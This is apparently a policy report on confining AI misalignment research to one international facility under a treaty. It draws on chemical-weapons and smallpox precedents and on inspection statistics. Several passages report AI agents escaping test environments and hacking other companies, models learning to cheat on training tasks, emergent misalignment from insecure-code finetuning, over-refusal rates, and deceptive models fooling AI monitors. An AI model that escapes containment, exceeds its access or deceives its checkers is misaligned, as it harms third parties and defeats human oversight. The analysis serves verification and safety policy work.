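Research on defences against chemical weapons has the tightest limits on location, probably because it is the easiest cover for a weapons programme. A university can make a few grams of a nerve agent for medical research without declaring it, but a state that wants even one gram to test its defences has to make it at one of two declared sites.

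The rules also restrict equipment. No reaction vessel at the single facility may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres. The production lines may not be set up to run continuously. Inspectors can check the vessel sizes with a tape measure, and the limits prevent a state from quickly turning its research facility into a factory.

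At least 180 days before work begins at a new facility, a state must send the convention's inspectorate its exact location, detailed diagrams and an inventory of equipment. It must give the same notice of planned changes. Every year the state reports what the facility made, by what methods, from which starting materials and for what purpose, and forecasts the next year's production. Inspectors visit the facility and monitor it with on-site instruments. They decide how often to visit based on the risk posed by the chemicals and the work.

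At the single facility, inspectors mainly confirm that the declared quantities are right and that the total stays within one tonne. At the smaller declared sites, they also check that the amounts fit the stated purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemicals. They do not choose the experiments or judge whether the research is worth doing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a "single" such facility for each state, and the state approves it, staffs it and sets its research programme. With 193 members, the treaty could in principle permit 193 facilities and 193 tonnes of agent. No state has to depend on a foreign host or share its defensive research with a rival's scientists. The arrangement is closer to licensing with a strict quota than to an international laboratory.

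The one-tonne quota works because an army would need far more for a large stockpile. A state could learn a great deal at its research facility but would still have to build a factory, which inspectors or spies might notice. AI research has no comparable limit, because a finding from a small experiment can be applied directly to a large training run already under way.

### Smallpox in two laboratories

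Smallpox is the closest precedent for the proposed single AI facility, because almost every laboratory in the world gave up its stocks of the virus. The virus lives naturally only in humans, so once vaccination had stopped its spread, laboratories became the most likely source of a new outbreak.

*Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in the World Health Organization's (WHO) 1988 history of the campaign against smallpox, describes how laboratory stocks of the virus were consolidated. In 1975 WHO began writing to governments and to 823 virus laboratories to ask who had the virus. It counted about 75 laboratories that did, but the true number was higher, because several directors who had said in good faith that they had none later found samples in their freezers. WHO asked the laboratories to destroy the virus or send it to an approved centre. By July 1977 only 18 still kept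 it.

In August 1978, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England caught the disease and died. Her mother also became infected but survived. The last natural case had occurred in Somalia ten months earlier. The head of the Birmingham laboratory killed himself, and the press covered the outbreak heavily. The following year, five of the eight European laboratories that still had the virus gave it up. The number of laboratories with the virus worldwide fell from 13 at the end of 1978 to seven at the end of 1979. By the end of 1983, only two remained, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta and the Research Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow.

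WHO had no power to force laboratories to give up the virus. Its governing assembly passed resolutions, including one in 1978 that "requests" laboratories outside the approved centres to destroy or transfer their stocks, as quoted by TWN, an advocacy group. Most directors agreed because they had kept the virus mainly to compare it with samples from suspected patients, and there were no more patients. South Africa's health ministry held out longest, but agreed after scientists had copied the virus's DNA in harmless fragments, which researchers could study without the live virus. AI companies would have much stronger reasons to keep their models, so a treaty could probably not rely on requests.

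The Atlanta and Moscow centres each moved their smallpox work into a new high-security laboratory with filtered air, sealed cabinets and showers for everyone leaving. According to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, the laboratories took more than three years to build and test, and all research on the live virus stopped during that time.

### Which smallpox experiments to allow

WHO also had to decide whether anyone should still study the virus. Experts who did not work with it themselves met in Geneva in February 1979 and concluded that research was justified for at least three more years. Laboratories in the Netherlands and Moscow had reported finding smallpox-like viruses in animal tissue, and if smallpox could survive in animals, the disease might come back. DNA analysis done as part of the permitted research later showed that these viruses were smallpox, most likely from laboratory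 stocks that had contaminated the samples through careless handling.

A WHO committee recommended in 1986 that both centres destroy their stocks the following year, but both still have them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report that the World Health Assembly considered destruction again in 1999 but postponed it so that researchers could finish essential work. An advisory committee to WHO now reviews research on the live virus. Its members have more recently judged that scientists still need the virus to develop antiviral drugs, but have disagreed about whether they need it for diagnostic tests. Inspectors check safety at both sites every two years. Other laboratories can obtain fragments of the virus's DNA if they agree not to pass them on or insert them into related viruses.

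An international committee can therefore review a small number of dangerous experiments for decades. But the two centres study one virus, and few scientists want to work on it. A committee for misalignment research might face hundreds of proposals a year in a field where the methods change every few months. The repeated delays also suggest that an exempt facility meant to be temporary could stay open longer than planned, since its scientists can usually name another experiment worth doing.

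### Forgotten vials and an explosion

Some stocks of the virus were neither on the register nor in the two secure laboratories. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* mentions forgotten stocks found in California and Tanzania in 1979, and predicts that others would be forgotten as staff left.

In July 2014 government scientists clearing out a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. Some of the virus was still alive. Nature (2014) reported that the vials were by then at the CDC and that officials would probably destroy them by January 2015. The vials had stayed in Maryland for more than 30 years after the United States became one of only two countries allowed to keep the virus.

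Forgotten samples weaken the idea that a violation is a clear sign of danger. An illegal uranium mine would be strong evidence of a weapons programme because nobody builds one by accident. A vial in an old freezer also breaks the rule, but it may just have been left behind by someone who retired without listing it. Old copies of model weights could be just as easy to forget, on a backup drive or in a former employee's cloud account, so inspectors who found them would still have to investigate intent.

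Some governments may also have lied. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after moving to the United States in 1992 that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox as a weapon. If so, the Soviet Union hosted one of the two approved centres while running a hidden programme with the same virus.

Accidents can also happen at approved sites. In 1994 Russia moved its smallpox stocks from Moscow to Vector, a state laboratory in Siberia and one of only two sites approved to hold the virus. In September 2019 a gas explosion during repair work at Vector started a fire, broke windows and burned a worker. Russian officials said there was no dangerous biological material in the room, and the explosion is not known to have released any smallpox.

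Guarding the remaining stocks may also matter less over time. The 1988 history noted that biologists could, with considerable effort, rebuild the virus from its DNA. By 2014, according to Nature, WHO had commissioned a report on the threat of terrorists using synthesised smallpox. The information needed to make the virus had spread even though the virus had not. AI safety research could have the same problem if the facility published enough about a dangerous model for others to rebuild it.

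### What an inspector could look for

Barnard and colleagues believed that the physical nature of uranium made a bomb programme impossible to hide. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits were known in relatively few places. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power. A secret programme would have to complete every step from the mine to the bomb unnoticed. The consultants added that their problem would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay, iron or another common material.

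Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, so in that respect it resembles enriching uranium. Research on methods is closer to the clay. Barnett's study found that much of it needs less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s fit in one server, which draws about as much power as four electric ovens and could equally be used for ordinary commercial work.

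At a chemical site, inspectors can measure vessels, track the starting materials and compare what went in with what came out. They could audit computing time at a declared AI laboratory in much the same way, but they could not tell from the total what the researchers had learned.

Model weights are most like the smallpox virus, because both are small and anyone with one copy can make more. The virus is still easier to control in some ways. People who work with it need protection, and *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* points out that if a country resumed vaccination, others would now suspect it of planning an attack. People can handle model weights without a vaccine, and a thief can send them abroad over a network without carrying anything out of the building.

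### A site for each rival

None of these arrangements made one country the only host. The Baruch Plan would have spread the Authority's plants and laboratories around the world so that no government would gain by seizing those on its soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets every member have its own facility. In 1979, WHO's experts recommended that no more than four centres keep smallpox virus. By the last years of the Cold War only two remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

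The sites that exist today are also national laboratories under international inspection. Only the 1946 plan would have had an international staff do the research, and the Authority it proposed was never created.

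## Would one facility make cheating easier to detect?

If exempt research were legal in only one place, inspectors who found a dangerous experiment anywhere else would know it broke the rules, but they would be little better at finding such experiments.

Suppose a treaty licenses forty national laboratories to do exempt research. An inspector visits one and finds a model that the staff have trained to hide its abilities. They may be studying how to detect such models, as they are licensed to do, or using that study as a cover for work on more capable AI. The inspector has to read the project's plans, question the staff and decide whether to believe them. If she doesn't, their government can reply that she misunderstood the science.

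If only the international laboratory may make dangerous models, even for research, an inspector who finds one at a national laboratory only has to establish what it is. The government can't defend it as safety research. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* made the same argument about uranium mines in 1946.

### An example with invented numbers

In an example with invented numbers, inspectors visit 1,000 laboratories, 50 of which are cheating. The inspectors have a 60% chance of seeing a suspicious experiment at a cheating laboratory. At an honest laboratory, the chance is 30% if honest laboratories hold licences for exempt research. If only the single facility may do the research, the chance at honest laboratories elsewhere falls to 1%, and the remaining cases are mostly mistakes and forgotten models.

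| | Licensed laboratories | Laboratories outside a single facility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating laboratories where inspectors see the experiment | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Honest laboratories where inspectors see it | 285 of 950 | 9.5 of 950 |
| Chance that a laboratory with the experiment is cheating | 30 ÷ 315 = 9.5% | 30 ÷ 39.5 = 76% |

Inspectors miss 20 of the 50 cheats under either rule. All of the improvement comes from honest laboratories, which now rarely have an innocent reason to possess such an experiment.

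This is Bayes' rule, which *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) applies to arms control. O'Neill measures the strength of evidence by dividing the chance of seeing it if a state is cheating by the chance if the state is honest. Here that ratio is 2 (0.6 ÷ 0.3) under licensing and 60 (0.6 ÷ 0.01) under exclusivity. The odds of cheating are 1 to 19 before the visit, and the discovery raises them to 2 to 19 under licensing and 60 to 19 under exclusivity.

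However, the rule would also change how states behave. In the 1980s, Reagan administration officials wanted verification systems to produce unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. O'Neill used game theory to show that a better system can leave inspectors less certain, because states that expect to be caught cheat less often. If exclusivity cut the share of cheats from 5% to 1%, the same discovery would mean only a 38% chance of cheating.

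Those who still cheated would probably hide their work better. Under licensing, a cheat can work in the open with a cover story. Without a cover story, cheats might hide the experiment so well that inspectors would see it at only 10% of their laboratories. Inspectors would then catch 5 of the original 50, and a laboratory where they saw the experiment would have a 34% chance of being a cheat. But a secret project can't recruit openly or use its country's large monitored data centres, so some governments might decide against it.

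Governments would also have to decide how much certainty they need. In the 1963 negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. A 76% chance of cheating might be too low to justify sanctions but more than enough to justify a surprise inspection. However, the MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) requires the United States and China to agree on every such inspection, so either could block one on its own territory.

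### How much would a register achieve?

The example favors the single facility because it assumes that inspectors know nothing about what each licensed laboratory is supposed to be doing. A licensing authority could require every laboratory to register its experiments in advance. Any unregistered experiment would then be a violation, whatever its purpose, so licensing would have a clear line too. Scher points out that under such a system a forbidden project can go ahead only if the authority misjudges it or someone evades registration, which is "itself a flagrant violation".

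Allowing only one facility would still help catch projects that laboratories register under a misleading description. To catch these, an inspector has to compare the experiment with the paperwork, and an honest study of deception may look much the same on paper as a dishonest one. It is much easier to check whether a building is the one permitted facility. But if the alternative is licensing with a good register, the true gain is smaller than the jump from 9.5% to 76%.

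### Which inspection methods would become simpler?

Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research and sorts them into four groups. Some would give states more confidence in one another without strictly being verification. A single facility, which he doesn't consider, would affect the groups differently.

| Target | Number | Examples | Effect of a single facility |
|---|---|---|---|
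| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, searches, sting operations | Violations are easier to recognise but about as hard to find |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, code review, registration of research plans, secure workplaces | Most are easier to apply to exempt research |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, limits on which models may run | Reviewers have fewer exceptions to check, but as many chips |
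| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Stopping the development or spread of AI that can do AI research | Little change |

The second group would benefit most. Inspectors could keep full-time auditors in one building instead of forty, and ban personal devices there. They would still need many of the same methods elsewhere. Scher expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to remain high-risk organisations during a halt, since they would have the necessary staff and chips even if they only ran existing models for customers. Two methods in the group, monitoring chip factories and chip-design software, do not depend on where safety research happens.

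Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to discover secret projects. Confining exempt research to one facility would help whistleblowers, because a technician who doesn't know whether an experiment is meant to improve safety still knows whether she works at that facility. Similarly, a researcher who took a job from undercover investigators couldn't claim to have thought the laboratory was licensed.

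These methods work only if someone is willing to use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member has ever done so.

### Experiments too small to find

Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge, partly because research can need so few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimates that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations in two leading models. He catalogued 36 innovations, all from the first and largest stage of training, and worked out from the original papers how much computation the inventors had used.

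"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. All the models in the paper were trained on a single machine with eight P100 chips, an older and weaker type. The training used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, or 1/250 of the amount at which monitoring begins under the MIRI draft.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for heat, unusual power use and shipments of chips, but a state could put the chips underground, release their heat into a lake or hide them inside a power plant. A cluster of eight chips would need little concealment. Scher and colleagues know of no method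 that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and making the research illegal outside one facility wouldn't make the chips easier to find.

Barnett's figures may understate what a secret programme would need. He counted only published experiments, not failed attempts, and the computation used to develop new ideas has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would learn to use them more efficiently. Barnett also studied ways to improve models, not misalignment experiments, which may need less computation because many start from an existing model.

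Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want more chips. It might develop a method on a small cluster and then try to use it in a large monitored data centre. Scher suggests that inspectors review the training code there for unfamiliar methods. This could stop a state from applying secret research in its largest data centres, but not from doing the research or applying it on a hidden cluster.

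Inspectors who found nothing wrong at the single facility would learn almost nothing about hidden programmes, because a state cheating elsewhere would have a strong reason to follow the rules at the shared site.

### Where does exempt research begin?

The 76% in the example depends on honest laboratories almost never having a forbidden experiment. If the rule were so vague that 10% of them had work that looked forbidden, the figure would fall to 24%.

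Negotiators might decide, for example, that only the facility may train models to deceive. But a games company might train a model to bluff at poker, and a bank might train one to keep customers' details secret. If inspectors had to decide whether such training involved prohibited deception, they would be judging purpose again. The treaty could limit the rule to general-purpose models above a certain ability level, but someone would have to measure that ability.

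Ordinary safety research also overlaps with exempt research. MAGIC would let outside scientists keep working on interpretability, but they may need a deceptive model to check whether their tools can detect one. They could send the tools to the facility, where staff would test them on its models and return the results. This would keep dangerous models in one place but make outside researchers wait.

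A company might also create a misaligned model by accident. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. Scher and colleagues propose that each state set up a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries that fall under the research restrictions. A similar rule for misaligned models could give companies a few days to report one and then delete it or transfer it to the facility. Inspectors could check whether a company had met the deadline without working out what its engineers intended.

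The line between research reserved for the facility and research allowed elsewhere would have to move as methods changed. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China approve it. The same procedure could be used to change which research is reserved for the facility, but frequent changes would make honest laboratories more likely to break the rules by mistake.

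### Companies that test their own models

Under a ban on frontier training, companies could still release small models and new versions of old ones, and they would first need to test them for dangerous abilities. If companies could run any test they liked, a state could disguise forbidden research as product testing.

The European Union already faces a similar problem. Anthropic has disclosed that its agents, like OpenAI's, escaped from test environments and hacked other companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers the European Commission's response. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents hacked three firms besides Hugging Face. It adds that the Commission could open formal investigations as early as December, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.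 Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some argue that the Act's research exemption excludes such testing.

A treaty could avoid that argument by requiring companies to send every new model to the facility for its dangerous tests. The rule would be simple, but the facility would then hold the weights of commercial models from many countries, and companies would have to wait for its results before releasing their models. If the facility's staff travelled to the companies instead, one organisation would still run all the tests, but no longer at a single site.

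A more practical compromise might be to let companies test a model as long as they don't change its weights. The MIRI draft makes a similar distinction by leaving prompting out of its definition of the methods used to create frontier models. Inspectors could compare a model's weights before and after the tests to confirm that they hadn't changed. Any retraining meant to draw out dangerous abilities would happen at the facility. Companies would miss some dangers, because some abilities may appear only after further training. The facility would therefore still have to retrain and test the most capable models.

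### Judging the work inside the facility

Inside the facility, location no longer helps to detect cheating. Every project there resembles something the treaty forbids, so somebody still has to judge its purpose. Scientists from one country might use an approved study of deception to learn how to build a better model. The management might also keep approving more capable models, each time because the last one was too weak for a realistic experiment.

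Inspectors would have better access at a shared facility than at a national laboratory. Daley explains that verification is hardest where permitted and forbidden work share a building, because inspectors who see enough to check compliance also see unrelated secrets. A government might, for example, keep them away from a computer that also runs military programs. The shared facility would do no national military work, so its members could let inspectors see everything. National data centres would still have this problem, and better tools for analysing inspection data could make it worse, because those tools would also reveal more about the inspected country.

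Scher's methods for declared organisations, such as reviewing plans, code and results, would be useful here. Several employees from different departments could also regularly certify that no forbidden work was under way. Scher considers such certification cheap but useless against a highly competent cheat.

The facility could also choose research that is easy to inspect. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggested that the international authority might leave some uranium deposits in the ground because it could not audit the mines properly, and might choose an enrichment method partly because it was easier to control. An AI facility could give each project a fixed computing budget, use an older model whenever a newer one wasn't essential, and turn down experiments that outsiders couldn't check. MAGIC's separate compartments would make inspection harder, because fewer colleagues could notice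 something wrong.

The consultants of 1946 wanted inspectors to do research themselves, but reviewers who work alongside the scientists may become reluctant to stop their projects. Member states could reduce this risk by appointing some outside reviewers for short terms. Neither kind of reviewer could fully control what staff learned, and staff would take some of that knowledge home.

### If AI agents do the research

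Scher expects that by the time any treaty takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it. This would make hidden programmes harder to find. A secret project today needs rare experts, who may report it themselves or whose colleagues may notice their disappearance. If AI agents could replace these experts, a government would need only chips, a capable model and a few trusted officials, which would leave hardly anyone to interview or to become a whistleblower.

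Finding a forbidden experiment at a company would also become weaker evidence that the company had cheated. An agent with a broad instruction to improve a company's safety filter might train a deceptive model to test it, though nobody had asked for one. An escaped agent could run a forbidden experiment on someone else's computers. If OpenAI's agents had retrained a model on Hugging Face's servers, inspectors would have found an illegal experiment at a company that had nothing to do with it. They would need detailed records of what each agent had done and on whose behalf.

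The testing rule would also need revision. A company could comply by keeping its own model's weights unchanged while that model, acting as an agent, trained another model during the test. The treaty would have to forbid changes to any model's weights during a test, and perhaps move tests of an agent's research skills to the facility.

AI agents could make supervision inside the facility easier. Reviewers could record every instruction an agent received and every command it ran, which raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people that closely. No human could read all these records, so other AI systems would have to do most of the checking. Because some of the models being checked would have been deliberately trained to deceive, reviewers would need good evidence that the checkers were not deceiving them too.

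States could also try to let only the facility run models able to do AI research. Scher discusses the related idea of restricting chips to approved models. But researchers can't yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and states couldn't enforce the rule on chips that inspectors hadn't found.

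## Would safety research go faster or slower in one laboratory?

A single facility would also have to produce good research. If the ban lasts until alignment research has made enough progress, a laboratory that slowed that research could prolong the ban by years.

Supporters of a single laboratory think safety researchers mainly lack expert colleagues, computing power and access to dangerous models, all of which it could bring together. Critics think the field needs many independent ideas, and that a laboratory under one management would try fewer of them.

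### What would researchers gain?

In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024), Frazier argues that research on AI risks needs data, computing power and expertise, and that no country has enough of all three. An international body could gather them and spare governments from bidding against one another for the same experts. Frazier also expects its scientists to be more independent than those at a national laboratory, who may have to justify their budget by helping the country's industry.

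Physicists have pooled their resources in shared laboratories for decades. In 1992 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant American particle accelerator, while CERN was working on a similar machine, the Large Hadron Collider, for about an eighth of the cost. The Large Hadron Collider cost an estimated $4.75 billion to build, according to Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues in *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022). Thousands of scientists use CERN's facilities, and few of their countries could have justified the expense alone.

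Much safety research does not need such a machine. Misalignment research is often limited by access to models. A company that would never share the weights of its newest model with forty universities might share them with one secure laboratory. Scientists there could also reuse one another's work. If one team spent three months training a model to hide its abilities, a second team could test its detection method on that model the next day. Today, the second team might have to train its own.

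Zhang and colleagues also report that international papers are more often highly cited. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined research from nine countries and the European Union between 2010 and 2019. Papers with authors from four or more countries were the most likely to be among the most cited in their field, followed by papers from three countries and then two. But this may be because strong scientists find foreign partners more easily. Most of these authors presumably stayed at their own institutions, so the figures are evidence for international collaboration but not for confining research to one laboratory.

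Frazier doubts that a CERN for AI would work, partly because AI researchers are spread across many places. He prefers something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which periodically assesses research by others. Confining exempt research to one laboratory would leave such a panel with only that laboratory's exempt work to assess.

### Five teams or one?

In their MAGIC proposal, Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising safety research could be inefficient, because a variety of approaches and research groups would probably make faster progress. They add that scientists could do much of the work remotely, so there is little need to move them to one site.

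Suppose five teams are trying to detect models that hide their abilities, and each has a 20% chance of success. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Merging them into one team at a single laboratory would therefore improve the odds only if that team had a better than 67% chance of success, more than three times that of each original team.

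The laboratory could also keep all five teams and let them work separately. If better equipment and shared models raised each team's chance to 25%, the chance of at least one success would be 76%. But if the director cancelled two of the five projects to concentrate on the most promising, each remaining team would need a 31% chance to bring the total back to 67%. The outcome depends more on whether management lets projects it considers unpromising continue than on how many sites the teams occupy.

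The advantage of separate teams shrinks if they share a blind spot. Suppose all five rely on the same assumption, for instance that a deceptive model will reveal its plans in its written reasoning. If the assumption is wrong, all of them fail. In each row of this table, a single team still has a 20% chance overall:

| Chance that the shared assumption is right | Each team's chance if it is right | Chance that at least one team succeeds |
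|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 40% | 46% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% |

In the last row, four of the five teams add almost nothing, and a pooled laboratory with a 30% chance would do better than all five combined. But relying on the same assumption would cap the laboratory's chance at 25% too. To reach 30%, its managers would have to hire people who doubted the assumption and give them computing time, because putting five like-minded teams in one building would only make them more alike.

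Pooling is also better if success requires more resources than any single team has. If an experiment needs 1,000 chips and each of five teams has 200, none can succeed alone, so a pooled laboratory with even a 10% chance is an improvement. Training a new kind of model at a realistic size might require pooling, but many misalignment experiments need only a few chips.

### Do smaller teams have newer ideas?

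The best-known evidence for keeping research groups small comes from a study that Nature published in 2019. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), describes its main measure, a disruption score based on how later papers cite a given paper. If they cite it but not the work it built on, it probably opened a new direction, and its score moves towards +1. If they cite both, it probably developed an existing idea, and its score moves towards −1.

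Wu and colleagues applied this to more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one member to fifty, by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. People working alone were about as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but their papers were 72% more likely to be in the top 5% for disruption. About two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared small-team and large-team papers by the same scientist and controlled for topic.

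In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the result was mostly an artefact. Large teams cite more references, which makes it more likely that a later paper citing their work will also cite one of those references, and this lowers the score. Huang and Xie compared each of 47 million papers with one of its references at a time and averaged the results. On this measure, disruption rose with team size, from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new score also distinguished Nobel Prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the old score did.

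Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). They point out that a paper's obscure references almost always produce a high score because few later papers cite them, so averaging over all references makes nearly every paper look disruptive. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, the old measure classed 107 as developing earlier work, and the new one reclassified 106 of those as disruptive. One of them reported a new state of matter in sodium soon after another group had produced it in rubidium, which does not seem like a new direction. When Lin and colleagues compared papers with equally long reference lists, large teams were still more likely to write those that strongly developed existing work.

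Neither side has settled the question, and the answer might not help negotiators much. Wu and colleagues found that computing and engineering were exceptions to their pattern, possibly because researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, which their data left out. All of these studies also measure the number of authors on a paper rather than the size of the laboratory, and a large laboratory can contain many groups of three.

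Wu and colleagues also found that, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from several large government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. This result is more worrying for a government-funded laboratory. They suggest that reviewers may be conservative, or that scientists may write cautious proposals to please them. If so, dividing the laboratory into small groups would not be enough. The laboratory might also need to give some groups computing time without asking what they expect to find.

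### What happened at ITER

The ITER fusion project, a reactor being built by thirty-five nations, shows how slowly an international laboratory can get started. According to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), construction began in 2010, and the original plan was to produce the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2018. In 2016 the project's council moved that date to 2025. In 2024 the project revised the schedule again, and operations are now due to start in 2034, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

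These dates make the latest delay look longer than it is, because the reactor will now be more complete when it starts. ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* says that, compared with the 2016 plan, the reactor will reach full magnetic energy three years later and start using its final fuel, a mix of deuterium and tritium, four years later. It attributes the delays to the pandemic and repairs to important components.

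Construction costs have also risen, and by 2018 they were more than €5 billion, or 82%, above the 2010 estimate, according to Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns* (2018). The 2024 plan added another €5 billion. In October 2025 the EU's auditors estimated Europe's share alone at €25.8 billion, according to Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (2026). Nobody can state the total precisely, because members mostly contribute components and most don't have to publish what they paid for them.

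Much of ITER's trouble came from building a machine that nobody had built before, whereas an AI laboratory could buy the same chips as any company and install them in an ordinary data centre. But some of ITER's problems came from having many governments in charge. Members divided the manufacturing among themselves, so Europe and South Korea each made sections of the same steel vessel, with different methods and tolerances. IFPiLM's *Nuclear physics* describes almost endless negotiation over changes, which had already cost tens of millions of euros. Osamu Motojima, then the project's director-general, said he had sometimes been prevented from hiring the best person regardless of nationality. Robert Iotti, who chaired ITER's council, replied that Motojima had not always been willing to resist political pressure, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*.

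An AI facility could avoid some of this if members paid in money and let the director hire on merit. Governments might still insist on staff quotas, especially if they joined partly to watch one another. ITER has also improved, and in July 2026 it installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early. But fusion scientists can wait a few years for a better machine, while a two-year delay at an AI laboratory could leave it studying models that companies had stopped using. If exclusivity were already in force, nobody else could do the work in the meantime. A treaty could let existing laboratories continue until the facility was running, to avoid a gap like the one that stopped smallpox research for more than three years.

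### A discovery the rule might have outlawed

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and six colleagues, all outside the leading AI companies, published *Emergent Misalignment*. They had retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards the model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026).

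In a second experiment, Betley and colleagues trained the model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The effect largely disappeared, suggesting that the code alone did not cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes that the effect depended on the intention the examples implied. A model that learns to insert flaws into a user's program without warning the user seems to learn something broader about what kind of character to play.

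This is an important warning to developers that a narrow mistake in the training data can change how a model behaves everywhere. The experiment also took little computation. Betley and colleagues repeated it on an open model with 32 billion weights. If each example contained about 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), one pass through the data would take roughly 6 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^23 FLOP that the MIRI draft would allow for further training of an older model.

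The MIRI draft would therefore probably have permitted the experiment. A rule that reserved deliberately misaligned models for one facility would probably have barred the experiment outside that facility, because Betley and colleagues intentionally trained a capable general-purpose model to sabotage its users' code. They could have applied to do the work at the facility, but their application would have described a study of insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) calls the broader effect surprising, and a committee with a long queue might well have preferred a project whose importance was obvious in advance.

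This is one success, picked with hindsight, so we can't use it to estimate how often small outside groups find something important, but it does show that they can do so without much money. It also shows how much they depend on access to companies' models, because Betley and colleagues could retrain GPT-4o only because OpenAI sold that service to the public.

A facility could offer similar access. Scientists elsewhere would submit training data and questions, and staff would run the experiment and send back the answers without releasing the model. Hausenloy and colleagues mention that some versions of MAGIC include a "compute bank" that researchers could use remotely. This would preserve much of the variety of independent research while keeping dangerous models in one place. But applicants would still have to wait, and the facility could refuse them.

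### Distance from the companies

Researchers at an international facility would be further from the companies whose models they study, and some kinds of misalignment appear while a company is training a model for sale. A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), found that a model can become broadly misaligned after it learns to cheat on tasks in a company's real training process. Scientists who received only the finished model might see the bad behaviour without being able to find its cause.

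A treaty could require companies to give the facility their training records and earlier versions of each model. The facility's staff could also spend time at the companies, though every visitor who learned how a company trains its models would be another person who could leak it.

Companies can also test one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, but that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models in many of its tests.

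A company that tests only its own models can miss problems its staff did not think to test for. The exchange let each company try the other's questions, and that kind of independence is an advantage in the five-team model. The exercise was modest because both companies chose to take part and neither could inspect the other's weights. Competition also gave them an incentive to look responsible, and a single public laboratory would have no competitors.

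Such exchanges could continue outside the laboratory if the treaty confined only retraining to it, because the companies queried each other's models without changing their weights.

### If AI does much of the work

Most arguments for gathering experts in one place assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

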